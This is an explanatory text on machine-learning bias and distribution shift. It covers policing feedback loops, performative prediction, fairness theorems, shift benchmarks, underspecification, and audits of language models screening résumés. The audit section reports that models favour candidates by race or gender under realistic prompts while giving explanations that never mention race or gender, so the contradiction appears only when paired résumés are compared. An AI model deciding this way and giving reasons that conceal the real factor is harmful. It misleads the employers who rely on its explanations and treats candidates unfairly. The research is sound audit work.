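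When the two districts have equal crime rates, the mix of colours settles at a random value, with the starting mix making some values more likely than others, and the police never learn that the rates are equal. If there are 40 balls of one colour and 10 of the other at the start, the same split as the errors in the benefits office, the first colour's share would usually settle between about 70% and 90%.

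When the rates differ even slightly, the result is more extreme. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all their time in the 11% district. If the urn holds equal numbers of each colour, on average 10 of every 21 new balls belong to the quieter district. That is just under half, so its share shrinks. The officer then visits less often and discovers less crime there, which shrinks its share again.

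Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Dividing patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have put 56.7% of officers in the busier district, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. But when reported and discovered crimes counted equally, the patrols still settled at the wrong split.

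The remedy is to discard a larger share of the records from places that are watched more. If a district gets 90% of the patrols, the police discard 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other district. In the benefits office, immigrants get 80% of the inspections, so the office would keep 20% of the 40 errors found among them, which is 8. It would keep 80% of the 10 errors found among native-born people, which is also 8. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program, this way in simulation, its predictions fluctuated widely around the right ratio.

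The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If inspectors also search immigrants' files more thoroughly, the bias remains. The evidence for both the feedback loop and the correction comes from mathematics and simulation, not from following a police force over several years.

The benefits program affects only which errors come to light, but some predictions change the outcome they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call these predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest route, which becomes wrong when many drivers follow it, and treats the problem as a distribution shift that the system's own release causes.

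Retraining is the usual response, and sometimes it works. Suppose 30% of a school's pupils would drop out without help, and the school gives enough help to lower the real rate by half a point for each percentage point predicted. A prediction of 30% leads to a real rate of 15%. After retraining, the program predicts 15%, the school helps less, and 22.5% drop out. Further rounds settle at 20%, where the prediction matches the result of acting on it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable and worked out when retraining will reach one. If each predicted point lowered the real rate by 1.5 points, the predictions would keep swinging between 30% and zero.

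A stable point can still be bad. The benefits program predicts recorded error rates of 4% and 1%, and its inspections then produce those rates. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, a manager who refuses training to employees with low predicted performance may make the predictions come true.

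### Why the test score looks fine

If the benefits office holds back some of its records as a test set, those records will also show error rates of 4% and 1%. A program that correctly gives 10% for both groups will then look badly wrong, as with the appraisals.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". A difference between two groups may be real or may come from the labels, and the dataset alone can't show which. So a tester needs information from outside the process that made the labels. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the cost figures with diagnoses and blood tests. The benefits office could examine 300 randomly chosen files from each group and would expect about 30 errors in each.

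Random checks are not always possible, since a court cannot release dangerous defendants to collect better data. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the evaluation data then come from the same decision system that people want to improve. Leaving out the cases with unknown outcomes doesn't help. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades as verification bias, in which a test's accuracy looks better or worse than it is because only selected patients received the definitive examination.

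Another approach is to ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed outcome. It scores the program in the ordinary way on patients whose outcomes are certain and compares its forecasts with experts' guesses for the rest. That is better than ignoring the uncertain patients, but experts who share the treating doctors' assumptions will carry those assumptions into the test.

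### Fairness measures that cannot all agree

Even with perfect labels, a program can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. This became a public dispute in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of being arrested again. ProPublica objected that among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants had been more likely than white defendants to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups.

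Both claims can be true at once. In this invented case, a program flags people from two groups of 100.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Rearrests missed | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| False discovery rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

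A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same fraction of rearrests in each. But a person who will not be rearrested is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. To raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, the program would have to flag 12 more people there who will not be rearrested, and half of its flags in group B would then be wrong.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict is general. If p is the fraction of a group who will be rearrested, then

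false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − miss rate)

where FDR is the false discovery rate. If two groups have the same FDR and the same miss rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. They set three conditions:

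- Among people with a score of 30%, say, 30% should turn out positive in each group (calibration).
- People who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who turn out negative should have the same average score in both groups.

The three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates. Calibration implies that the average score in a group equals p, the share of its members who are positive. If y is the average score of the positives and x that of the negatives, then py + (1 − p)x = p, so x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, that is possible only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly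 equal rates.

The theorem applies to human judges as much as to programs. The choice of which measure to give up depends on who is harmed by each mistake, and the theorem does not settle it.

The theorem also takes the labels as given. In the benefits office, the true rates are equal but the records show 4% and 1%, so an analyst would conclude that some disparity is unavoidable, even though the inspectors created it. Loftus and colleagues note that a program can satisfy these measures and still preserve a bias in the labels. The health program, for example, was calibrated on cost and preserved the bias in that label.

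*Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the Dutch university newspaper Cursor, describes a report that Hilde Weerts wrote for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. Weerts concludes that fairness methods can measure how many more men than women a hiring program selects, but cannot determine whether there is a good reason for the difference.

### Does measured implicit bias predict behaviour?

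*A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared scores on the Implicit Association Test, the timed sorting task, with 250 outcome measures. The test reliably predicted 59.6% of them, but the average correlation was 0.079, so the scores accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in outcomes.

Critics consider that too weak to be useful. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, found no evidence that the test measures anything implicit, or that it adds a practically significant amount of predictive power beyond asking people about their attitudes. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, an editorial in a collection of research on the test, also calls the gain over self-report negligible.

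According to *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, Anthony Greenwald, who introduced the test with colleagues in 1998, argues that statistically small effects can have large social effects. Some arithmetic supports him. If half of all people score high on the test and half of all decisions are unfavourable, then with a correlation of 0.079, high scorers make 54 unfavourable decisions in 100 and low scorers make 46. That difference would matter over a million decisions. But the calculation assumes that the correlation holds for real decisions and reflects a causal effect, which critics doubt.

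Defenders of the test also have some evidence that it adds to self-report. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* found that white Americans' implicit attitudes to race and to black hairstyles each helped predict how far they supported a black plaintiff who sued a company over her natural hair, beyond what their stated attitudes predicted. This is one narrow outcome, and expressing support in a study is easier than hiring someone.

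The two sides disagree less about using the test to judge individuals. The same person often gets a different score on a second attempt, and the health-care review concludes that the test is no use for labelling someone racist or sexist. So a firm can't clean its training data by testing its appraisers and deleting the work of those who score badly.

Most of the routes in this section don't depend on the outcome of this dispute. The cost label would underestimate black patients' needs even if no doctor were prejudiced and the whole gap came from poor bus services. The benefits office's records would mislead a program whether its inspectors acted from open hostility, unnoticed habit or an old instruction from a manager, and an uneven start is enough to set off the feedback loop. A program can use part-time work as a proxy for sex, whatever made the appraisals unfair. Biased judgements are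 the one route where implicit bias could be the cause. Even there, researchers can detect the bias by having people judge identical work under different names, without a theory of how those people think.

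## Benchmark experiments on changed data

A benchmark is a fixed dataset, with rules for training and scoring, on which researchers compare learning methods. Ordinary benchmarks split their cases at random into training and test sets, but researchers studying distribution shift split them by place or time. They train a model on some hospitals, countries or years, then compare its score on held-back cases from those with its score on cases from others. This lets them count the extra errors on the changed data, for which theory gives only an upper limit.

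### Splitting by place and time

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, ran such a test for pneumonia screening on 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. A change of dates can matter even within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a model that looks for Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. The AUC was 0.76 on patients from February 2020 to February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution that overlapped with the first but ran until January 2022. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

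When AI systems are tested on new data, one kind of mistake may increase more than another. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that most programs still caught over 85% of diseased patients at outside hospitals. But specificity fell by up to 24% for some, so they raised many more false alarms.

Accuracy may also drop mainly in one group of cases. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In some, the test cases come from places missing from the training data, such as a new hospital or a new wildlife camera. In others, every group appears in training, and the main score is the model's score on its worst group. One dataset has 523,846 satellite images from five regions of the world, to be classified by land use. A model got 55.3% of the images right in the Americas and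 32.8% in Africa, its worst region. If nine in ten test images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, its average would be 53%, which would hide the much lower accuracy in Africa.

A model's accuracy may fall in a new place because the task there is harder for any model, rather than because the model has transferred badly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, therefore compare the imported model with the best one they can train locally. If the imported model is wrong 30% of the time and the local one 20%, the "relative regret" is 30/20 − 1, or 50%. On five datasets often used to study fairness, including the COMPAS records, they trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest, for example on white men and then on non-white women. The regret was small. This doesn't show that the datasets are free of prejudice,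 because the calculation assumes their labels are correct.

### A new test set for ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, for almost a decade. Many suspected that years of tuning had fitted the classifiers to the particular pictures in its test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller collection, copying the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 11% to 14% lower for ImageNet and 3% to 15% lower for CIFAR-10.

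The newest classifiers lost the least accuracy, though they should have lost the most if tuning were to blame. Each percentage point gained on the old test set went with a gain of more than one point on the new set. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder, and that accuracy depends heavily on small details of how people clean the data. This shift was about as mild as anyone could arrange on purpose, whereas a hospital that installs a program doesn't try to copy the conditions of its training.

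The ranking of the classifiers held up much better than their scores, and Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern elsewhere in *Accuracy on the Line*. They compared accuracy on old and new data for many models and several tasks, including classifying satellite images and wildlife photographs. Models that were more accurate on the old data were also more accurate on the new data, regardless of their design, training set size or length of training, and the correlation was stronger than existing theory would predict. A buyer could then use ordinary test scores to choose between programs, while expecting lower scores in use.

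The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 pictures and for Camelyon17, the only medical dataset tested. Models using Camelyon17 look for tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals.

### Models that differ only in a random number

Underspecification can ruin a forecast even when the model has exactly the right form. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects β others a day at the start and stays infectious for D days, so cases at first grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D. That rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.4 and D = 5 (0.4 − 0.2) and when β = 0.25 and D = 20 (0.25 − 0.05), so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But at the peak, 15% of the population is infected at once under the first pair and 48%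 under the second. A computer fitting the model to the early counts can find either pair, depending on where it starts searching.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same weakness in larger systems with a simple procedure:

1. Train the same model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so sets the model's starting values.
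2. Check that the copies score about the same on the ordinary test.
3. Give them stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe some behaviour that matters in use.
4. See whether the copies now differ by more than chance would explain.

The experiment used two image classifiers. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. BiT was first trained on a much larger collection, JFT-300M, a step known as pretraining, and all its copies started from the same pretrained version. The table gives the average accuracy of each classifier's copies, with the standard deviation in brackets, in percentage points. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical copy lies from the average.

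| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Pretraining on more data narrowed the gap considerably. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points and BiT's by about 31. But the BiT copies still varied in accuracy under stress, and on images with altered contrast their spread was many times larger than on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as models grow, underspecification may account for a larger share of the remaining room for improvement. These models date from 2020, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the procedure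 works on any system that someone can afford to train more than once.

A copy's ordinary test score did not reliably predict its score on the distorted pictures. This is compatible with the trend that Miller and colleagues found, because they compared models of very different quality, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose ordinary scores were within a fraction of a point of each other. A test score can be a good reason to prefer an 86% model to a 76% one without helping to choose among thirty models at 86%.

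#### Eyes, skin and kidneys

The same thing happened with medical systems designed for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on these photographs than on the ordinary test, by more than the smaller number of new-camera photographs would explain. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

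Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions also varied more in performance within some skin types than overall. Chance was an unlikely explanation for the extra variation in one of the darker types (798 test images, p = 0.03), but could explain it in a lighter type (437 images, p = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and one p-value of 0.03 among four skin types tested is modest evidence. If the result holds up, chance differences in training can affect which patients a model serves worst.

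The kidney experiment tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Kidney injury is about equally common at all hours, but doctors order a broad set of blood tests for most patients in the morning and extra, narrower sets at other times for patients they are worried about. The team trained 15 versions of the model, using three designs with five random seeds each, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main accuracy measure. The team then moved the patients' records to a different time of day and removed the blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between versions. These changes also altered the decisions of two versions that differed only in their seed, but mostly for different patients.

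D'Amour and colleagues also looked for gender stereotypes in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In one experiment, a hundred versions of the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about, say, a doctor and another person. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The team measured how closely each version's tendency to link "she" or "he" with an occupation followed the real share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy, so a firm could not tell from the test score whether it had picked a strongly or mildly stereotyping version.

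Simple models can also perform unpredictably on changed data. Researchers built 1,000 versions of a linear formula that predicts pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Versions with similar scores on British participants in UK Biobank differed widely on participants of other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the versions' scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

These experiments probably underestimate the problem, because changing the seed covers only a small part of what could vary. They also imply that a stress test is evidence only about the trained copy tested, so a hospital that later installs a retrained copy is using one it has not tested.

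### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to what the model should detect. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer program that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they judged cancerous. In real use, the program is supposed to help doctors make that judgement, so they would not have marked the skin yet.

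Marks that a hospital prints on its images can do similar damage. Suppose a developer pools 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, and each hospital prints its own marker in the corner. Pneumonia appears in 40% of the X-rays from the first hospital, which treats very sick people, and in 5% of those from the second. A program that reads only the marker gets an AUC of about 0.75 on a random test split of the pooled images. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The developer could discover this by testing the program on each hospital's images separately before deploying it.

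Only some shortcuts improve the ordinary test score. The ink does, because the doctors may have known things about the patient that the picture doesn't show. A program that ignores the ink will score worse on the ordinary test, so an engineer who selects by that score will discard it. But when D'Amour and colleagues trained a model without the time stamps in the kidney records, it did equally well on the ordinary test. Somebody who knows how a ward works can therefore forbid that shortcut without lowering the score, but they would have to think of it themselves, because nothing in the data shows that it is needed.

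### Training methods designed for shift

Researchers have invented many methods that use data from several places to find patterns common to all of them. Koh and colleagues found that existing methods did not close the gap in performance between old and new data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that compares nine methods on seven datasets under equal conditions. Ordinary training, when carefully implemented, did as well as the best published methods on every dataset.

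Benchmark results depend heavily on how researchers choose a method's settings, such as how fast the model learns. If they use answers from the new hospital to choose, the method benefits from information it will not have in real use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

Later comparisons look similar, with some exceptions. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a test under three conditions. Ordinary training averaged 52.7% across them, and thirteen special methods averaged between 53.0% and 54.9%. The paper's own method averaged 65.4%. All of that gain came from one condition, where it scored 59.9% against 21.1% for ordinary training. It did slightly worse than ordinary training in the other two. So a special method can help a great deal when the shift is the kind it was designed for.

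To explain the disappointing results, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) conjecture in *Finding lost DG* that a method's success depends mainly on how it trades accuracy on the training data against the complexity of the model. If so, a developer can manage the trade-off directly, with ordinary training and a limit on complexity. To set the limit, the developer leaves out each hospital in turn, trains on the rest, and picks the limit that works best on the hospitals left out. This takes some computing time but requires no new theory of what the hospitals have in common. Experiments on DomainBed supported this approach.

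### Changed inputs or changed answers

Most of these benchmarks use pictures, which usually contain nearly everything needed to label them. A table of facts about a person leaves a lot out, so Liu and colleagues suspected that the relation between inputs and right answers would change more often with tables. For their benchmark, WhyShift, they tested 22 methods on census and traffic data, mostly by training in one state or city and testing in another.

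To split a loss in performance between changed inputs and a changed relation between inputs and answers, they used a technique from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. It reweights the cases from both places to a shared mix, giving more weight to the kinds of case common in both. The inputs match on that mix, so if the model still does worse with the new place's answers than with the old place's, the relation must have changed. The technique attributes the rest of the loss to changed inputs.

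Liu and colleagues looked at 169 pairs of places between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changed relations accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of the pairs, though they give the share as 80% in their introduction. The table shows the seven settings they studied most closely. R² measures how well a straight line through the models' scores predicts accuracy in the new setting from accuracy in the old one. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 means that the old score doesn't help predict the new one.

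| Task and change | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relations | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
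| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi journey time, New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

The trend that Miller and colleagues described holds in the top two rows, where most of the change was in the inputs, and is weak or absent in the others. It doesn't weaken steadily as the share rises, since it fits Bogotá better than Oregon. The shift in the top row's income example is also artificial, because the researchers created it by sampling people of different ages. Still, choosing a program for Oregon by its score in California is about as good as choosing at random.

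In Puerto Rico, the loss was largest for university-educated people in jobs such as management and teaching. Liu and colleagues guessed that the model lacked a fact that matters there, which is how well a person speaks English. An invented example shows how a missing fact can look like a changed relation. Suppose that in both California and Puerto Rico, 80% of graduates in these jobs who speak good English earn over $50,000, and 40% of the others do. If 90% of the graduates speak good English in California and 25% in Puerto Rico, then 76% earn over $50,000 in California and 50% in Puerto Rico. For a model given only people's education and job, the right answer differs between the two places. If the model is also given how well they speak English, only the mix of people differs, and reweighting or ordinary training can correct for that.

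When the researchers added English proficiency from the census, the loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same addition did not noticeably help a Californian model in South Dakota. They also found that, on a small budget for new data, adding data on 250 Puerto Ricans from the group with the largest losses helped more than adding data on 250 chosen at random. They present both results as illustrations, and if a different fact were missing, someone would have to guess what it was.

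Reweighting old records helps only when the inputs have changed. If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the team has to find the missing fact or collect new labels, so misdiagnosing the cause can waste its effort. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) describes an enlarged study of 45 methods on 172 pairs of datasets. Methods that guard against the worst case did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of basic model and its settings mattered more. In the original study, a small set of labelled cases from the new place greatly improved the choice of settings.

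### Fairness at the next hospital

A program that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another, because error rates for two groups can change by different amounts. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on images from Spain, Vietnam and elsewhere in the United States. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups' rates of the more dangerous error, which is missing a disease or declaring an ill patient healthy.

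With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Methods that discourage a model from using age as a shortcut closed the gap in Boston while the AUC stayed about the same. However, in one task, the models with smaller gaps gave probabilities whose reliability differed more between groups, which fits the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues.

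The models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate at the other hospitals, as Miller and colleagues would predict. Fairness carried over less consistently. Yang and colleagues compared the models' fairness in Boston with their fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a patient characteristic. In five, the correlation was negative, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, it was positive but weak. The correlation was almost perfect (0.98) for fluid around the lungs, compared by age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung, compared by sex and race together.

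One model was moved in the other direction, from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly classified ill men and ill women as healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Checking the Stanford figures more carefully could not have revealed that gap.

Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a model. For each model, they trained a second program to predict a patient's age, sex or race from the model's internal features. Across 42 tests at outside sites, choosing the model whose features were least predictive of these traits led to smaller gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. They note that this approach has exceptions, because sex is a real cause of some diseases, such as breast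 cancer, and a model should use it in those cases. The evidence on race is limited because only the Boston and Stanford datasets record it.

At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI. Yang and colleagues argue that a developer's assurance that a system was fair when tested is therefore not enough, and that hospitals should keep measuring each group's results.

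### Shifts that researchers choose

The people who build a benchmark choose which changes to include. Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to WILDS only if the shift caused a large loss of accuracy. They left out several datasets where it did not, including records of police searches for weapons, road scenes from different places and product reviews from different years. All ten WILDS datasets show a gap because they were selected for it, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often a change of place does harm. WhyShift likewise includes only pairs with losses above 8 points, 169 in all, from American census data and a few traffic datasets.

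Artificial changes to data are easier to control but may not resemble any that occur in real use. Koh and colleagues cite models that handled distorted images well but failed on images from a different dataset, and a method that improved results on a standard image collection but consistently worsened them on satellite images. In some fields, even testing at a second site is rare. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a review of kidney imaging, notes that most studies use past records from a single centre.

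The right answers in a benchmark also come from finished records, so no doctor has acted on the program's output. This matters for the kidney model because its predictions depend partly on which blood tests doctors order and when. If the model were warning doctors on a real ward, they would probably order extra tests for the patients it flagged, and those orders would become part of the input for its next prediction.

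## Experiments on bias in hiring and other judgements

A benchmark can't reveal a prejudice that is already in its labels. Audit experiments avoid this problem because the researcher doesn't need to know whether an applicant deserves the job. The researcher prepares two applications that are identical except for one sign of group membership, usually a name, and gives both to the same decision-maker. Both deserve the same treatment, so if one set of names does better over many pairs, the names must be the cause.

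### From employers to language models

Economists ran the early audits by sending fictitious résumés to real employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses two of these experiments as a human baseline. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that in Boston and Chicago, applicants with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms and found a gap of 1.6 points.

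Gao and colleagues then gave similar pairs to 14 large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they made four pairs of candidates and asked the models whether to call each candidate for a phone interview. The models had to answer only "yes" or "no".

The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs only the white-named candidate got a "yes", and in 443 only the black-named one did. White-named candidates therefore had an advantage of 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points.

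The average gap can be small even when a name often changes the answer for individual applicants. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Roughly 2,180 of these favoured the black-named candidate and 1,460 the white-named one, so most of the differences cancelled out and left a gap of only 3.0 points.

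### Realistic requests bring the bias back

Earlier audits had found that one sentence telling the model not to discriminate removed the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still worked when the request was more like one a company would make. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender. Every request included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to several paragraphs on equal opportunity.

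With a simple request, the instructions worked, and the gaps between groups were about 2 points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The table shows how the racial gap changed in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

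| Request, always with an anti-bias instruction | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple request, answer yes or no | Close to zero |
| With details about Meta, answer yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| With details about Meta, reasons before the answer | Not measurable |
| The same, with the "top 10%" rule | The gap returned |

Across all the models, the gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for some single instructions. Every gap favoured black candidates over white ones or women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller.

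Meta's culture is the same for both candidates, so describing it in the request gives no reason to treat them differently. This is a covariate shift, because the requests have changed but equal treatment is still the right answer. An employer who tested a model with only the simple request would have approved it and found the bias only in real use.

Acceptance rates may explain part of the difference between the two tests. A name can change a decision only when the decision is close, and a model that accepts nearly everyone makes few close decisions. In the simple test, Gemma-2 27B, one of Google's open models, accepted 95% of candidates, so its racial gap could not have exceeded about 10 points even if every rejected candidate had been white. Mistral Small 24B, from the French company Mistral, accepted 87% of candidates in the simple test and 40% in the realistic one, while its racial gap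 grew from 2 points to 11. Acceptance rates can't explain everything, because Gemma-3 27B still accepted 83% in the realistic test and showed a gap too.

Karvonen and Marks also considered whether phrases about diversity on Meta's careers page had pushed the models towards black and female candidates. They deleted those phrases, and the gaps stayed about the same size. Details about General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

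#### A college in place of a name

Résumés without names can still contain clues to race. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés, listing membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white colleges in the same two cities. The models favoured candidates from the historically black colleges.

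A college also indicates prestige and the kind of education a person received, so the line does not isolate race as cleanly as a name does. Karvonen and Marks built the correction described below from other texts, in which race was stated openly or signalled by names. The correction also reduced the college gap, which is the best evidence that race played a part.

#### Reasons that do not mention race

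Firms may not be able to catch discrimination by reading the explanation a model gives for its decision. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender in any condition where the decisions were biased. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason at length, had changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed. Those explanations did not mention race or gender either.

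In one example, the same career in military computing appears under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The model recommends interviewing Williams, citing transferable skills, and rejecting Baker, citing a lack of modern technology experience. Either explanation would look reasonable to a manager who saw only that one, so the contradiction shows up only when somebody runs both versions.

### Correcting the model from the inside

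Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and gender while the model was processing a résumé. As a language model reads, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at each of its layers. The correction works on these numbers:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and record the numbers at each layer.
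2. Average the numbers for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after an adjustment for how much each number normally varies, gives a direction that tracks race or gender.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every list of numbers to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else as it was.

Suppose texts about white people average 2 along the race direction and texts about black people average 6. The midpoint is 4, so résumés at 5.5 and 1 both move to 4. In symbols, the list v becomes v − (v·u − b)u, where u is the direction, v·u is the position of v along it, and b is the midpoint.

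The correction brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It worked on real résumés even though the directions came from invented scenarios. This matters because an earlier attempt by other researchers had transferred poorly from one style of request to another.

The correction lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic test, it also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 54% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias. But raising the less favoured group's acceptance rate to match the other's increases the average by only half the gap, so a rise of 13 points looks too large to come from that alone. An employer would need to check who the extra candidates were.

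The method also requires access to a model's internal numbers, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it to the four open models but not to the commercial ones, because customers can change only the requests they send.

### Why audits disagree about who gains

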